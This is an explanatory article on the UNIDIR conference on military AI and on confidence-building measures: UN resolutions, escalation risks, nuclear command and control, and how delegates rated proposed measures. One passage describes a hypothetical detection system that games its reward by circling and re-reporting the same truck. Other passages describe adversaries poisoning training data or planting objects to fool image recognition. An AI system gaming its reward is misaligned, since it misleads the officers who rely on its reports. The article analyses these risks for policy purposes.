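# Risk reduction and confidence-building measures for military AI at the UNIDIR Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics

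## The conference and the idea of a confidence-building measure

The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics is a two-day meeting in Geneva on artificial intelligence in defence and international security. It is organised by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN that depends on voluntary contributions. UNIDIR publishes research on weapons and arms control and brings diplomats together with specialists, but it does not negotiate or regulate. The conference has met twice, on 27–28 March 2025 and on 18–19 June 2026, both times at the Palais des Nations and online. One of its subjects is the danger that armed forces using AI will misread one another in a crisis, or act before their governments have time to think. Another is what rival states could do to reduce that danger short of a treaty. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building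 measures.

UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme runs the conference as part of its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, a series of expert meetings it launched in 2024 with Microsoft's support. Microsoft and six governments (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea and Switzerland) fund the programme's work on AI, according to Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark I*, the first of three UNIDIR reports on the 2025 conference. Advai, a firm that tests AI for defence customers, also backed that conference, and two of its staff spoke there. The Netherlands and Korea have a further stake in the subject because they sponsor the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

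Attendance is open. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025*, the programme of the first edition, lists diplomats and serving officers alongside academics, civil society groups and people from companies as different as Google and Volvo. The sessions followed six themes that the Roundtable had picked at its first meeting, in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024:

- knowledge and capacity-building
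- trust-building
- the human element
- data practices
- life cycle management
- addressing destabilization

Of the six themes, trust-building and addressing destabilization are the two relevant here. The destabilization session covered instability that AI might cause or worsen. It consisted of two short talks and two longer presentations, one of them on the Dutch defence AI strategy. The trust-building session was a ninety-minute panel of ambassadors from China, France, Italy, Korea, the Netherlands and Pakistan. Neither the United States nor Russia had an ambassador on it, though a scholar from Russia's Diplomatic Academy sat on the panel about the human element. For 2026, UNIDIR replaced the six themes with four broader ones, ranging from the technology itself to "reflections for the present and the future".

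Neither programme includes a vote or the adoption of a declaration or any other text. UNIDIR (2026) describes the conference as a platform for dialogue whose results feed into negotiations elsewhere, and UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* includes a notice that speakers alone are responsible for the views they express. This matters for reading the reports on the 2025 edition, because Afina and Mannsperger often state a speaker's position in the main text and name the speaker in a footnote. For example, their sentence about what "China sees" as the central problem of AI governance is based on one ambassador's contribution to one panel. By contrast, at each summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a number of invited states adopt an outcome document. The Netherlands began that series in 2023, outside the UN.

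### The UN talks around the conference

Both editions of the conference took place close to a step in a very new UN process. Before December 2024, the General Assembly had never passed a resolution on military AI, and the two AI resolutions it passed earlier that year deliberately excluded the military domain. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own forum, a group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States nominate the experts, who study a subject and report on it. Other military uses of AI, such as software that helps commanders choose a course of action, had no regular place on the UN's agenda.

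Resolution 79/239, of 24 December 2024, gave them one. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* calls it the General Assembly's "first-ever resolution on this topic". In the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, 165 states voted for the draft and only North Korea and Russia voted against. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the risks named in the draft included miscalculation, escalation, an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation to non-state actors. The draft also asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others, which were due a few weeks after the 2025 conference.

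The Secretary-General's report, A/80/78, appeared on 5 June 2025. It was the first by a Secretary-General on military AI, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The Assembly then adopted resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5. The United States had supported the 2024 text, but Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that it voted against this one on the ground that the resolution could lead towards a system of global governance. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no.

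A second resolution from the same session divided states far more. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The nine included France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

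Resolution 80/58 also called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, where states would discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing and new proposals for norms, and next steps. UNODA was to send a factual summary to the First Committee. The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026, and UNIDIR opened its second conference the next morning. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia rejected any binding measure. The participants reached no consensus on measures, though most wanted to continue the discussions.

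States also discussed where to hold further talks. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which every UN member may join. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that several of them wanted the group to concentrate on a few specific topics, including confidence-building measures. China supported a new UN process. Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus, and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, where any single state can block a result. The United States stayed away. Its absence matters more for confidence-building than for many other subjects, because these measures are meant for states that fear each other and the United States is one of the most capable military users of AI.

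By early November 2026 the UN had adopted the Korean–Dutch resolution for a third year running, according to the Korean government's news site in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The timing suggests that this was the First Committee's vote, since the full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December. The site files the news under "structured dialogue", among other terms, and the next round of talks may take that form. Autonomous weapons remain the subject of a separate resolution, which 163 states supported, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

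### What a confidence-building measure is

In disarmament, the UN defines confidence-building measures as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension", and to build mutual trust between countries. Puscas's UNIDIR study, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from this definition. Escalation here means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not.

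Troop movements illustrate the reasoning behind such measures. When a state moves several divisions towards a border for an exercise, its neighbour can see the movement but not the purpose, and has to decide whether to mobilise. If it does, the first state sees an army assembling opposite its own and faces the same decision. If the first state announces the date, place and size of the exercise some weeks earlier, its neighbour can more easily believe that the movement is an exercise and can check what it observes against the notice. The notice doesn't reduce the number of troops or resolve any dispute between the states. Puscas makes the same point about peace processes, where a measure can help negotiations without addressing the root causes of the conflict.

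States used confidence-building measures for centuries before they had a name for them, but the name and most of the models come from the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a pair of telegraph links, one by wire and one by radio, so their leaders could reach each other directly in a crisis. They used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which restricted some military activities in international waters and included provisions on notifying each other of naval exercises. Both agreements dealt with the narrow risk that a crisis or a naval encounter would turn into a war that neither government had chosen, and neither took any warheads out of service.

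The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities, announce them in advance and invite observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made its measures verifiable, partly through on-site inspections, and tied limits on the number of troops in an exercise to a duty to announce the exercise beforehand. These inspections came 23 years after the hotline agreement. The Vienna Document of 1990 kept them and added a yearly exchange of military information. The European documents covered troops, tanks and exercises, which observers could count in person.

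Unlike a treaty, a confidence-building measure is usually voluntary, and no court or treaty body enforces it. Even so, Puscas observes that other governments have reacted sternly when states abruptly dropped long-standing practices of this kind, such as reporting on their own nuclear activities. The two categories also overlap. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea rules both rest on signed agreements, and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a treaty, exchange declarations about their laboratories and vaccine plants as confidence-building measures.

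Governments in the expert group on autonomous weapons have disagreed for years about how confidence-building measures should relate to binding rules. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, are among those that want binding rules, and they insist that voluntary measures must not become a substitute. Türkiye prefers to prioritize the measures and proceed step by step. The United Kingdom argued in 2023 that a binding instrument could not reduce risk by itself, and that states would need confidence-building measures to put any future instrument into practice. A state's enthusiasm for confidence-building is therefore a poor guide to how far it is willing to go. Puscas notes that each government's statements on the measures tend to match the position it already held on a treaty.

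Verification means checking that another state does what it has promised. A confidence-building measure may come with verification, as in Stockholm, or without it, as in Helsinki. A UN expert group on outer space suggested in 2013 that states ask two sets of questions about any measure. The first set is about carrying it out (who does what, when, how and for what benefit), and the second is about demonstrating it, including who will be able to confirm that it has happened. Many measures have good answers only to the first set. The term can cause confusion in discussions of AI, because engineers also use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its specification. That is part of testing and evaluation, and an army can do all of it without any other state finding out.

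This last point separates confidence-building from a state's own safety work. A defence ministry that tests its targeting software thoroughly makes an accident less likely, which benefits everyone, including its rivals. But the rivals do not know about the tests and cannot take them into account. If the ministry tells them how it tests, or invites them to compare methods, it begins to build confidence. A state can take such a step alone, since Puscas allows for unilateral measures as well as bilateral and multilateral ones. But she also holds that the procedures must be jointly developed and applied to create trust, so a unilateral step is probably best seen as an opening offer.

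Puscas sorts the measures into three kinds, which she draws from practice in cyber security, outer space, biological weapons and European security. Through transparency measures, states share information, such as their planned spacecraft launches. Through cooperation measures, they work together or keep a communication channel open. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), for example, each name a contact point that the others can reach about a cyber incident. Through constraint measures, states promise to refrain from certain activities. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks states may hold within three years.

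The kinds of measure overlap somewhat. A promise to announce troop movements implies a promise not to make unannounced ones, which looks like a constraint. Puscas counts a measure as a constraint only if the constraint is in its original wording. Her tables list several pages of transparency and cooperation measures but only one constraint, the Vienna Document. States have accepted such limits mostly in bilateral or regional settings, and much less often in the worldwide forums where they now discuss military AI.

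## Miscalculation, escalation and AI in nuclear command and control

Advance notice of a military exercise works because both sides know which mistake it is meant to prevent. The mistakes AI might cause are less familiar, so UNIDIR began its project on confidence-building measures by mapping them. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) classifies the ways AI could make armed conflict more likely or harder to contain, but leaves the choice of measures to later work.

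One of her scenarios shows the difference between a technical accident, a miscalculation and escalation, which people often confuse. A surveillance drone is following movements along a tense border. Its navigation software cannot interpret a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and houses, and the drone strays into the neighbouring country's airspace. This is a technical accident, because the drone's operators did not intend it. If the neighbour's commanders take the flight for a deliberate provocation, that is a miscalculation, which means acting on a wrong interpretation of an adversary's behaviour or of the situation. If they then fire on the base that launched the drone, the conflict escalates.

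Software faults, miscalculation and escalation can each happen without the others. A fault in supply software may send equipment to the wrong depot without alarming another state. Commanders can misjudge an enemy even when all their software works, and may then hold back rather than escalate. Governments also escalate on purpose, to send a signal or to gain something.

Unintended escalation can be accidental or inadvertent. Accidental escalation starts with a misstep, such as the wrong use of a weapon. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state deliberately does something it considers harmless but crosses a line that matters to its adversary. Better testing makes accidents less likely, but it does little about inadvertent escalation because the equipment may have worked perfectly. States have to learn where their adversaries' lines are to prevent inadvertent escalation, and AI may also move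 those lines. Puscas cites research suggesting that governments find some technologies more escalatory than others even when the damage is the same.

### From technical faults to security risks

Puscas divides the risks into two clusters. The first, which covers the technology and how people use it, consists of safety, cybersecurity and human–machine interaction risks.

Safety risks are failures that nobody intended. Many AI systems are brittle: they work well under the conditions they were trained in and fail outside them. Software that has learned to recognise ships from thousands of images may still miss one in unusual weather. Designers can also specify a task badly. In one hypothetical case, a system earns a reward for each military truck it detects and learns to circle a small area, reporting the same truck repeatedly. An intelligence officer who sees only the count might conclude that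 a convoy is assembling.

Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks. An attacker may extract information about a model, corrupt its training data or stop it from working.

Human–machine interaction risks arise when people rely on a system too much or too little, even if it works as designed. The best evidence comes from American Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down friendly aircraft after classifying them as missiles. Operational training had already revealed that the system could make this error, but nobody corrected it or added it to the training protocols. The operators had trusted the system "without question", and investigators did not find them negligent.

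The second cluster covers the global security risks of miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of AI itself, to more states and armed groups. It can contribute to miscalculation because a government may not know what rules a newcomer follows when using its weapons.

The first cluster leads to the second partly by affecting what decision makers believe. Puscas cites an estimate that open sources make up 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence activity in many countries. If an adversary floods those sources with fabricated videos and text, they can end up in an AI-generated summary that a minister reads. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a researcher Puscas interviewed, suggested that intelligence reports may need to disclose whether AI produced them.

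Faster systems can also lead to escalation, even if they make no more errors than people do, because they leave less time to catch the errors. In another of Puscas's scenarios, an air-defence system mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack. The system is set to respond within eight seconds and launches interceptors. Another state's warning system identifies these as an incoming threat, and that state may order a counter-attack. A person with ten minutes to assess the warning might have recognised the glare.

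Puscas observes that leaders in past crises have usually looked for a way out, and that accidental wars have been relatively rare. This is a reason to doubt that a single software error would start a war. It is also a reason for caution about automation, because a machine would not have the fear of loss that makes leaders hesitate. Puscas accepts that the worst scenarios remain partly speculative. She was writing less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and her remarks on what language models cannot do are now dated. Her classification depends less on the state of the technology, because even with a much better model, adversaries can still deceive it and users can still trust it too much.

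### Two mechanisms from the 2025 conference

Speakers at the 2025 conference described in more detail how an error could spread. *Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger's volume on technology, draws on a talk by Ben Fawcett of Advai to describe a planted false detection. An adversary tricks image-recognition software into reporting an object that is not there, perhaps by placing something physical in front of the camera. The software feeds an indicators-and-warnings matrix, which analysts use to judge whether an attack is coming. The false report changes their assessment, which they share with allies before anyone finds the error.

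Sharing a false detection can make it more convincing. Analysts in three capitals may take one another's agreement as confirmation, although all three rely on the same detection. An attacker may also want operators to hesitate over a genuine warning, which they may do if they learn that their system is easy to fool.

Afina and Mannsperger distinguish three kinds of test. Reliability tests check whether a system performs as its maker claims, robustness tests check how it handles unfamiliar inputs, and security tests check whether it withstands deliberate attack. A system can pass the first two and still be deceived by a planted object. Fawcett's firm sells this kind of testing, so he has an interest in the argument. The sequence in the passage is plausible, but the passage gives no example of it happening.

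Arnaud Valli, head of public affairs at the company Comand AI, said that armed forces increasingly combine AI systems from different developers and countries. Each system may work well alone, but commanders may no longer be able to understand or predict what the combination does, a problem that tests of single systems may miss. It also becomes harder to say who is responsible for the result.

At the same conference, two researchers from the Peace Research Institute Oslo gave an example from finance of how quickly a combination of systems can fail. A trading company installed a software update on only seven of its eight servers and had no automatic check that the installation was complete before trading began. The result was catastrophic within 45 minutes. Military networks differ from trading systems in many ways, but they also contain components that different people update at different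 times. Afina and Mannsperger leave open at what point a combination of separately tested systems creates risks of its own. This question is harder for rival armed forces, because nobody can test their systems against each other in advance. One proposed response is military-to-military talks on escalation scenarios.

Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark III* reports a conference contribution by Naveen Kumar Samuel Kori of the Centre for Public Policy and Good Governance on the disputed border between India and China, where the terrain is hard to reach. AI could be used there in surveillance drones, facial recognition and software that predicts incidents. If such a system mistook civilians or a harmless crossing for a threat, the incident might easily escalate.

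### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

The 2025 conference reports contain only one short passage on AI in nuclear command and control, and it describes the work of another body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Dutch foreign ministry established the commission in 2023, with 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers. According to Afina and Mannsperger, its workstream on peace, security and stability, one of four, examined AI in nuclear command and control and whether language models could help people acquire weapons of mass destruction. They report no findings on nuclear command. The commission published its own guidance report in September 2025.

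For the 2026 conference, UNIDIR scheduled a panel on the convergence of AI with other disarmament fields and a forty-minute conversation with Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The programme does not indicate whether either session dealt with nuclear command. UNIDIR has put a recording of the conference online.

In her 2023 study, Puscas cautions that nobody outside the governments concerned can know how much AI their nuclear systems already contain. Armed forces have been slow to bring digital technology into these systems because they fear new vulnerabilities, and many older components are probably still analogue. However, the United States and Russia are both modernising their systems. AI might play different roles in early warning, decision support, communications and the launch decision.

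AI seems most attractive for early warning. Satellites, radars and other sensors produce more data than people can examine quickly. Software could spot unusual movements of troops or equipment and classify what a remote sensor has detected. Puscas cites research from 2022 in which a neural network improved the detection of targets in radar signals. Better detection would make a surprise attack harder, and better classification could prevent false alarms. But software could also misread ordinary human activity as preparation for war, and a government might raise its alert level in response. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), which studies catastrophic risks, likewise lists more frequent false alarms among the dangers of military AI. The sources disagree more about how reliably AI would help than about whether it could.

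Decision-support software can combine reports, predict an enemy's next move and suggest responses. Companies were already demonstrating language models for conventional battle management in 2023. A leader who receives three options from such a system can reject them all, but may never learn of other options that the system left out.

Communications links carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. Software could in principle detect intrusions or route messages around damaged links. It would also give attackers another way in, and a forged or delayed message could be as dangerous as a false radar track.

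Governments have been most cautious about automating the launch decision. The United States and the Soviet Union explored automation for nuclear deterrence during the Cold War and concluded that people had to analyse the information and decide on a launch. Puscas expects nuclear-armed states to move slowly here because AI is too vulnerable and unpredictable. She thinks AI is more likely to influence delivery, for example through uncrewed aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. In her most extreme scenario, an intruder tampers with an autonomous launch platform's data, and the platform misclassifies another state's rocket test as an attack.

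AI outside the nuclear forces could also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and a rule about nuclear command systems would not address that risk. If AI improves sensors and makes conventional weapons more precise, so that a state's nuclear forces are easier to find and destroy, that state may doubt it could retaliate after a first strike. It might then threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. This could happen even if the rival's AI is worse than it looks, because governments tend to plan around what they fear an adversary can do.

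### What a human decision can correct

Most governments that address the subject promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows what this promise achieves and where it falls short.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and on 1 day in 10,000 it raises an alarm although there is no attack. Over a million days, one would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

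0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

The system is very accurate by ordinary standards, but about 99% of its alarms are false because attacks are much rarer than errors. This result depends heavily on some of the assumptions and very little on others.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| No change | about 1% |
| Detection rises from 99% to 99.9% | about 1% |
| False alarms fall to 1 day in 100,000 | about 9% |
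| A second, fully independent system raises the alarm on the same day | about 99% |
| In a crisis, the chance of attack that day is 1 in 1,000 | about 91% |

The calculation supports the promise of human control. In the original example, a machine that launched at every alarm would launch by mistake about a hundred times for each real attack. A person who knows that an attack out of the blue is very unlikely has good reason to wait and look for other evidence.

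It also shows how AI could improve warning. Reducing false alarms helps much more than slightly raising the detection rate. Adding a second source helps most, but only if its errors are independent of the first source's. If both systems use the same model, or if the same planted object deceives both, their agreement is much weaker evidence. In the worst case they always err together, and the chance that an alarm is real stays at about 1%.

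The last row of the table shows a less obvious weakness. The officer on duty has to estimate the chance of attack that day from intelligence. Suppose an AI-generated assessment wrongly convinces her that a severe crisis has begun. She now puts the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000, and when the alarm sounds she considers it 91% likely to be real, although the true figure is still about 1%. The warning system has performed no worse than usual and a human has full control of the decision, but she is relying on a miscalculation produced by software.

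Human control over launch is therefore necessary but not enough. It protects against a false alarm only if the person has time to question the alarm and some information that did not pass through the same software. Afina and Mannsperger report that Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, speaking about AI-enabled weapons in general at the 2025 conference, proposed that a policy on human involvement should state why it is needed, what kind and at what point. If the purpose is to prevent a launch on false warning, people need to exercise judgement when the system interprets its sensor data as well as when a leader decides.

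### National pledges and the General Assembly

Existing pledges differ in how much of the nuclear decision-making process they cover. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the final decision but leaves warning and decision support open. France and the United Kingdom have promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and the word "informing" can extend that promise to warning and intelligence. Puscas notes that the United States used similar language about nuclear weapons in a declaration on military AI in February 2023. Even the broader wording does not specify how closely people must check the software's output.

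The Chinese–American statement is the clearest sign that rivals can reach agreement in this field. Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University told the 2025 conference that it was a concrete outcome of long-running unofficial talks between scholars from the two countries. Afina and Mannsperger more cautiously credit the talks "at least in part". It is hard for outsiders to establish how much the talks contributed.

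According to *Arms Control Today*, the UN General Assembly first attempted to address the risks of AI in nuclear command and control with resolution 80/23 in 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) lists the sponsors of the original draft as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons.

The demand for human control in UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 goes beyond the launch decision. In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten the time they have to respond. It also mentions malfunctions, intrusion and false outputs. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell relevant forums how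 they carry out those policies. The second request could be more useful than another general pledge because it asks states to describe their procedures.

Every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). They included China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, even though the text takes note of their own pledges. The pledges still stand, but each government remains free to decide what its pledge requires, and other states have little means of checking whether it complies.

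ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious move towards risk reduction, still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Assembly stressed an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures to keep nuclear command under human control. It also placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

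## The measures proposed and how states rated them

In July 2024, UNIDIR published a study by Puscas that listed ten possible measures. The study was the second half of the project that began with her map of the risks. It came out before both conferences and more than a year before the General Assembly called for confidence-building over nuclear command. Puscas offered the measures as ideas to consider and cautioned that they did not necessarily reflect UNIDIR's position. They cover any use of AI that affects international security, including some uses outside the armed forces.

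### Ten proposals

By main purpose, three of the ten proposals are transparency measures, five are cooperation measures and two are constraints. Puscas did not sort them by type, and she points out that a proposal's type can change depending on how states carry it out.

Under the transparency measures, states without a national AI strategy would write one. States would also outline how they conduct legal reviews, which check whether a new weapon would break international law, and publish what they have learned about testing and evaluating AI systems.

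The cooperation measures are more varied:

- Technical experts would agree on definitions and standards for AI safety, perhaps in a new intergovernmental forum.
- Officers from different armed forces would meet, for example once a year, to discuss doctrine, rules of engagement and scenarios that might escalate.
- Governments would fund civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity, and support unofficial exchanges between scientists.
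- States would work against proliferation and deliberate misuse, for instance by raising AI risks in the bodies that deal with biological weapons.
- The General Assembly or another body would create a group of governmental experts to work out further measures.

The first constraint is an agreement among states to limit or give up uses of AI that are too dangerous. They might make it through a joint declaration that is politically but not legally binding. The Chinese–American statement on nuclear decisions, which came four months after the study, is close to what Puscas describes. The other constraint is a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, with red lines for their deployment and ways to avoid unintended escalation. Puscas leaves states to decide where to set the limits and red lines.

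### What the delegates thought of them

UNIDIR put the list to delegates from all the UN's regional groups at a closed workshop in late May 2024. For most proposals there were two ways of carrying them out, which made sixteen options in all. The delegates scored every option twice on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Acceptability stood for political acceptance and feasibility, and impact for the positive effect they expected. These are some of the average scores:

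| Option | Kind | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | transparency | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish lessons from testing and evaluation | transparency | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military-to-military talks on escalation scenarios | cooperation | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree limits for high-risk uses | constraint | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | constraint | 3.0 | 3.2 |
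| Start a new international forum on AI safety | cooperation | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a group of governmental experts | cooperation | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates found national strategies the easiest to accept, but expected the most from agreed limits. Puscas suggests that a government gives up little politically by adopting a strategy, whereas limits imply a commitment. A strategy may reassure other states that a government intends to use AI responsibly, but it does not open a communication channel between adversaries or settle how they would handle an incident. A United Nations document, A/80/237, notes that an increasing number of states have adopted strategies for AI in the military and security domains.

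The military talks scored well on both scales, probably because they deal with dangerous situations without committing anyone to more than talking. The only other option to score at least 3.4 on both was raising awareness of AI risks in other disarmament bodies.

Paying to train other countries' legal reviewers scored 3.3 for acceptability, and publishing information about one's own legal reviews scored 3.0. Puscas interprets this as a sign that states are willing to strengthen national capacities but somewhat reluctant to share information.

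Proposals for new institutions ranked last. Small delegations worried about finding the staff for another set of meetings, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Delegates gave unofficial exchanges between scientists 3.5 for acceptability, so they did not object to AI safety as a subject. Some also gave the proposed forum high scores.

Puscas calls the results illustrative, and they are little more than that. Her report does not name the states or give their number. Fourteen of the sixteen options scored between 3.1 and 3.6 for impact, so the differences are mostly small. If twenty delegates voted, one delegate changing a score from 4 to 2 would lower the average by 0.1. The order of neighbouring rows in the table therefore means little, though the 1.2-point gap between national strategies and a new expert group is harder to dismiss.

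Some votes may also have been tactical. Puscas suggests that states campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons may see a voluntary code of conduct as harmful to their position, even if they think it would be useful. The votes also predate the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. By June 2026 many states wanted an open-ended working group, so the dislike of new bodies either has weakened or was mainly about the type of group they had voted on.

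### Two other lists

In July 2025, four months after the first conference, UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme published a road map with ten recommendations, one for the UN's members together, two for regions and seven for national governments. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace and Security* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) puts a new UN process on military AI first, although the delegates of 2024 had shown little enthusiasm for new bodies. States could use this process to agree on principles, turn them into voluntary norms later, and develop confidence-building measures.

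The road map suggests four such measures, none of which is a constraint: voluntary exchanges of information, advance notice of certain AI-enabled exercises or deployments, joint groups of technical experts from different armed forces, and a mechanism for reporting incidents and near-misses. Advance notice was not on the 2024 list. It copies the Cold War practice of announcing troop movements but is weaker because it is harder to verify. Observers at an exercise can count tanks and compare the number with the notice, but they can't see whether software or a staff officer chose the route.

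Several of the national recommendations would support the international ones. For example, Persi Paoli and colleagues want armed forces to keep detailed logs of decisions on AI systems and to report malfunctions up the chain of command. Governments would need these records to tell their neighbours about incidents.

An earlier list came from outside the UN. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many different tasks. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, describe seven measures:

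- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- system cards, which document a model's intended uses, limits and test results
- watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-generated content
- joint red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities
- table-top exercises
- shared datasets and evaluations

Companies build most of these models, so they could carry out many of the measures without waiting for governments. Puscas recounts that when states were slow to agree on how to implement similar measures for outer space, commercial operators worked out their own best practices to protect their investments. The AI workshop's report, whose contributors include authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reflects what developers can do and does not cover legal reviews or rules of engagement. But marks of origin address forged videos and documents in a crisis, a danger that UNIDIR's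 ten proposals hardly touch. A state could promise on its own to mark the AI-generated material it uses in diplomacy.

Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that the measures have weaknesses. People can remove watermarks or add them to authentic content. Outsiders have trouble checking a system card, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. Hotlines work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought that China's military regarded such measures as a disadvantage. Another thought that Chinese officers cared more about avoiding blame for a mistake, while American officers gave priority to avoiding escalation.

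### Incident reporting in practice

UNIDIR's 2024 study, its road map and the 2023 workshop all include some form of incident reporting. How would it work between rivals? The two sets of questions from the UN's outer space experts, about carrying out a measure and about confirming it, help to find the weak points. Suppose that two hostile neighbours agree to report any AI-enabled drone that crosses their border without orders. They might answer as follows:

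| Question | Carrying it out | Confirming it |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The air force that operates the drone | The neighbour's air-defence command |
| What? | A notice that the drone has strayed, with its position and course | A radar track that matches the notice |
| Why? | The neighbour is less likely to see a provocation | A false notice could hide deliberate spying |
| When? | Within minutes, with an explanation after an investigation | As soon as the neighbour can compare the notice with the track |
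| How? | A direct line between duty officers | The neighbour's own sensors and, later, extracts from the drone's log |

The neighbour can confirm when and where a drone crossed the border, but not why. Only the drone's records could show that a software fault changed its course, and the operator controls those records and may want to keep them secret. A state could therefore send a drone on purpose and blame the software, though the neighbour would soon stop believing that excuse if the state kept using it. After a first, real accident, the notice might still give commanders the few minutes they need to hold back.

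Near-misses are harder to verify. If targeting software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and an operator notices in time, nobody outside that army knows. Other states would have to rely on the army's honesty, and they couldn't tell whether an army that reported nothing had no near-misses or had hidden them. Shoker and colleagues leave open what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one, and how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and privacy. They mention that other industries use anonymous data and trusted third parties. A neutral body could similarly collect anonymous reports of near-misses from armed forces, so that engineers everywhere would learn from them without any government learning about a particular rival.

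The space experts also distinguished measures on capabilities from measures on behaviour. For AI, behaviour seems the better starting point, since a neighbouring state can observe what a drone does much more easily than what its software can do. Starting with behaviour also avoids some arguments about definitions. When delegates at the 2024 workshop complained that AI has no agreed definition, others answered that diplomats had developed measures for outer space without defining a space weapon.

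Talks on escalation scenarios pass part of the test more easily, because each side attends and so knows they took place. But neither side can see whether the other's officers change their orders afterwards.

### The record of voluntary reports

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have long reported on themselves, but UNIDIR's own specialists, whose views Puscas summarises, found that states submit their forms rarely and inconsistently. Some governments lack trained staff, but unwillingness to report is the larger and more persistent problem.

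The forms that states do submit can also do damage. A state may declare no major changes even though its biotechnology industry has advanced a great deal. Its agencies may run out of time or fail to coordinate, and submit incorrect information. Another government that compares the form with public information will then find a discrepancy and have no easy way to tell a clerical mistake from concealment. Critics have also complained that the questions on the forms are becoming outdated as science advances, which would probably happen faster with AI.

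Puscas replies that a voluntary promise still creates a political obligation, as the stern reactions to states that abruptly stopped reporting on their nuclear activities show. Other governments notice when a state stops reporting after doing so regularly for decades, but they have much less reason to protest when a state misses a form that many others also fail to submit. The obligation seems to grow out of regular reporting, so a new reporting scheme could not count on it at the start.

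A habit of reporting might begin with a few states that are willing to report regularly. Delegates at the 2024 workshop disagreed about this approach. Several pointed out that confidence-building measures for cyber security had worked well at the regional level. Others feared that small groups would settle on local standards that nobody could later extend worldwide. Delegates agreed more widely that poorer states would need training and money to take part, and some wanted this support to go further than it had in other fields.

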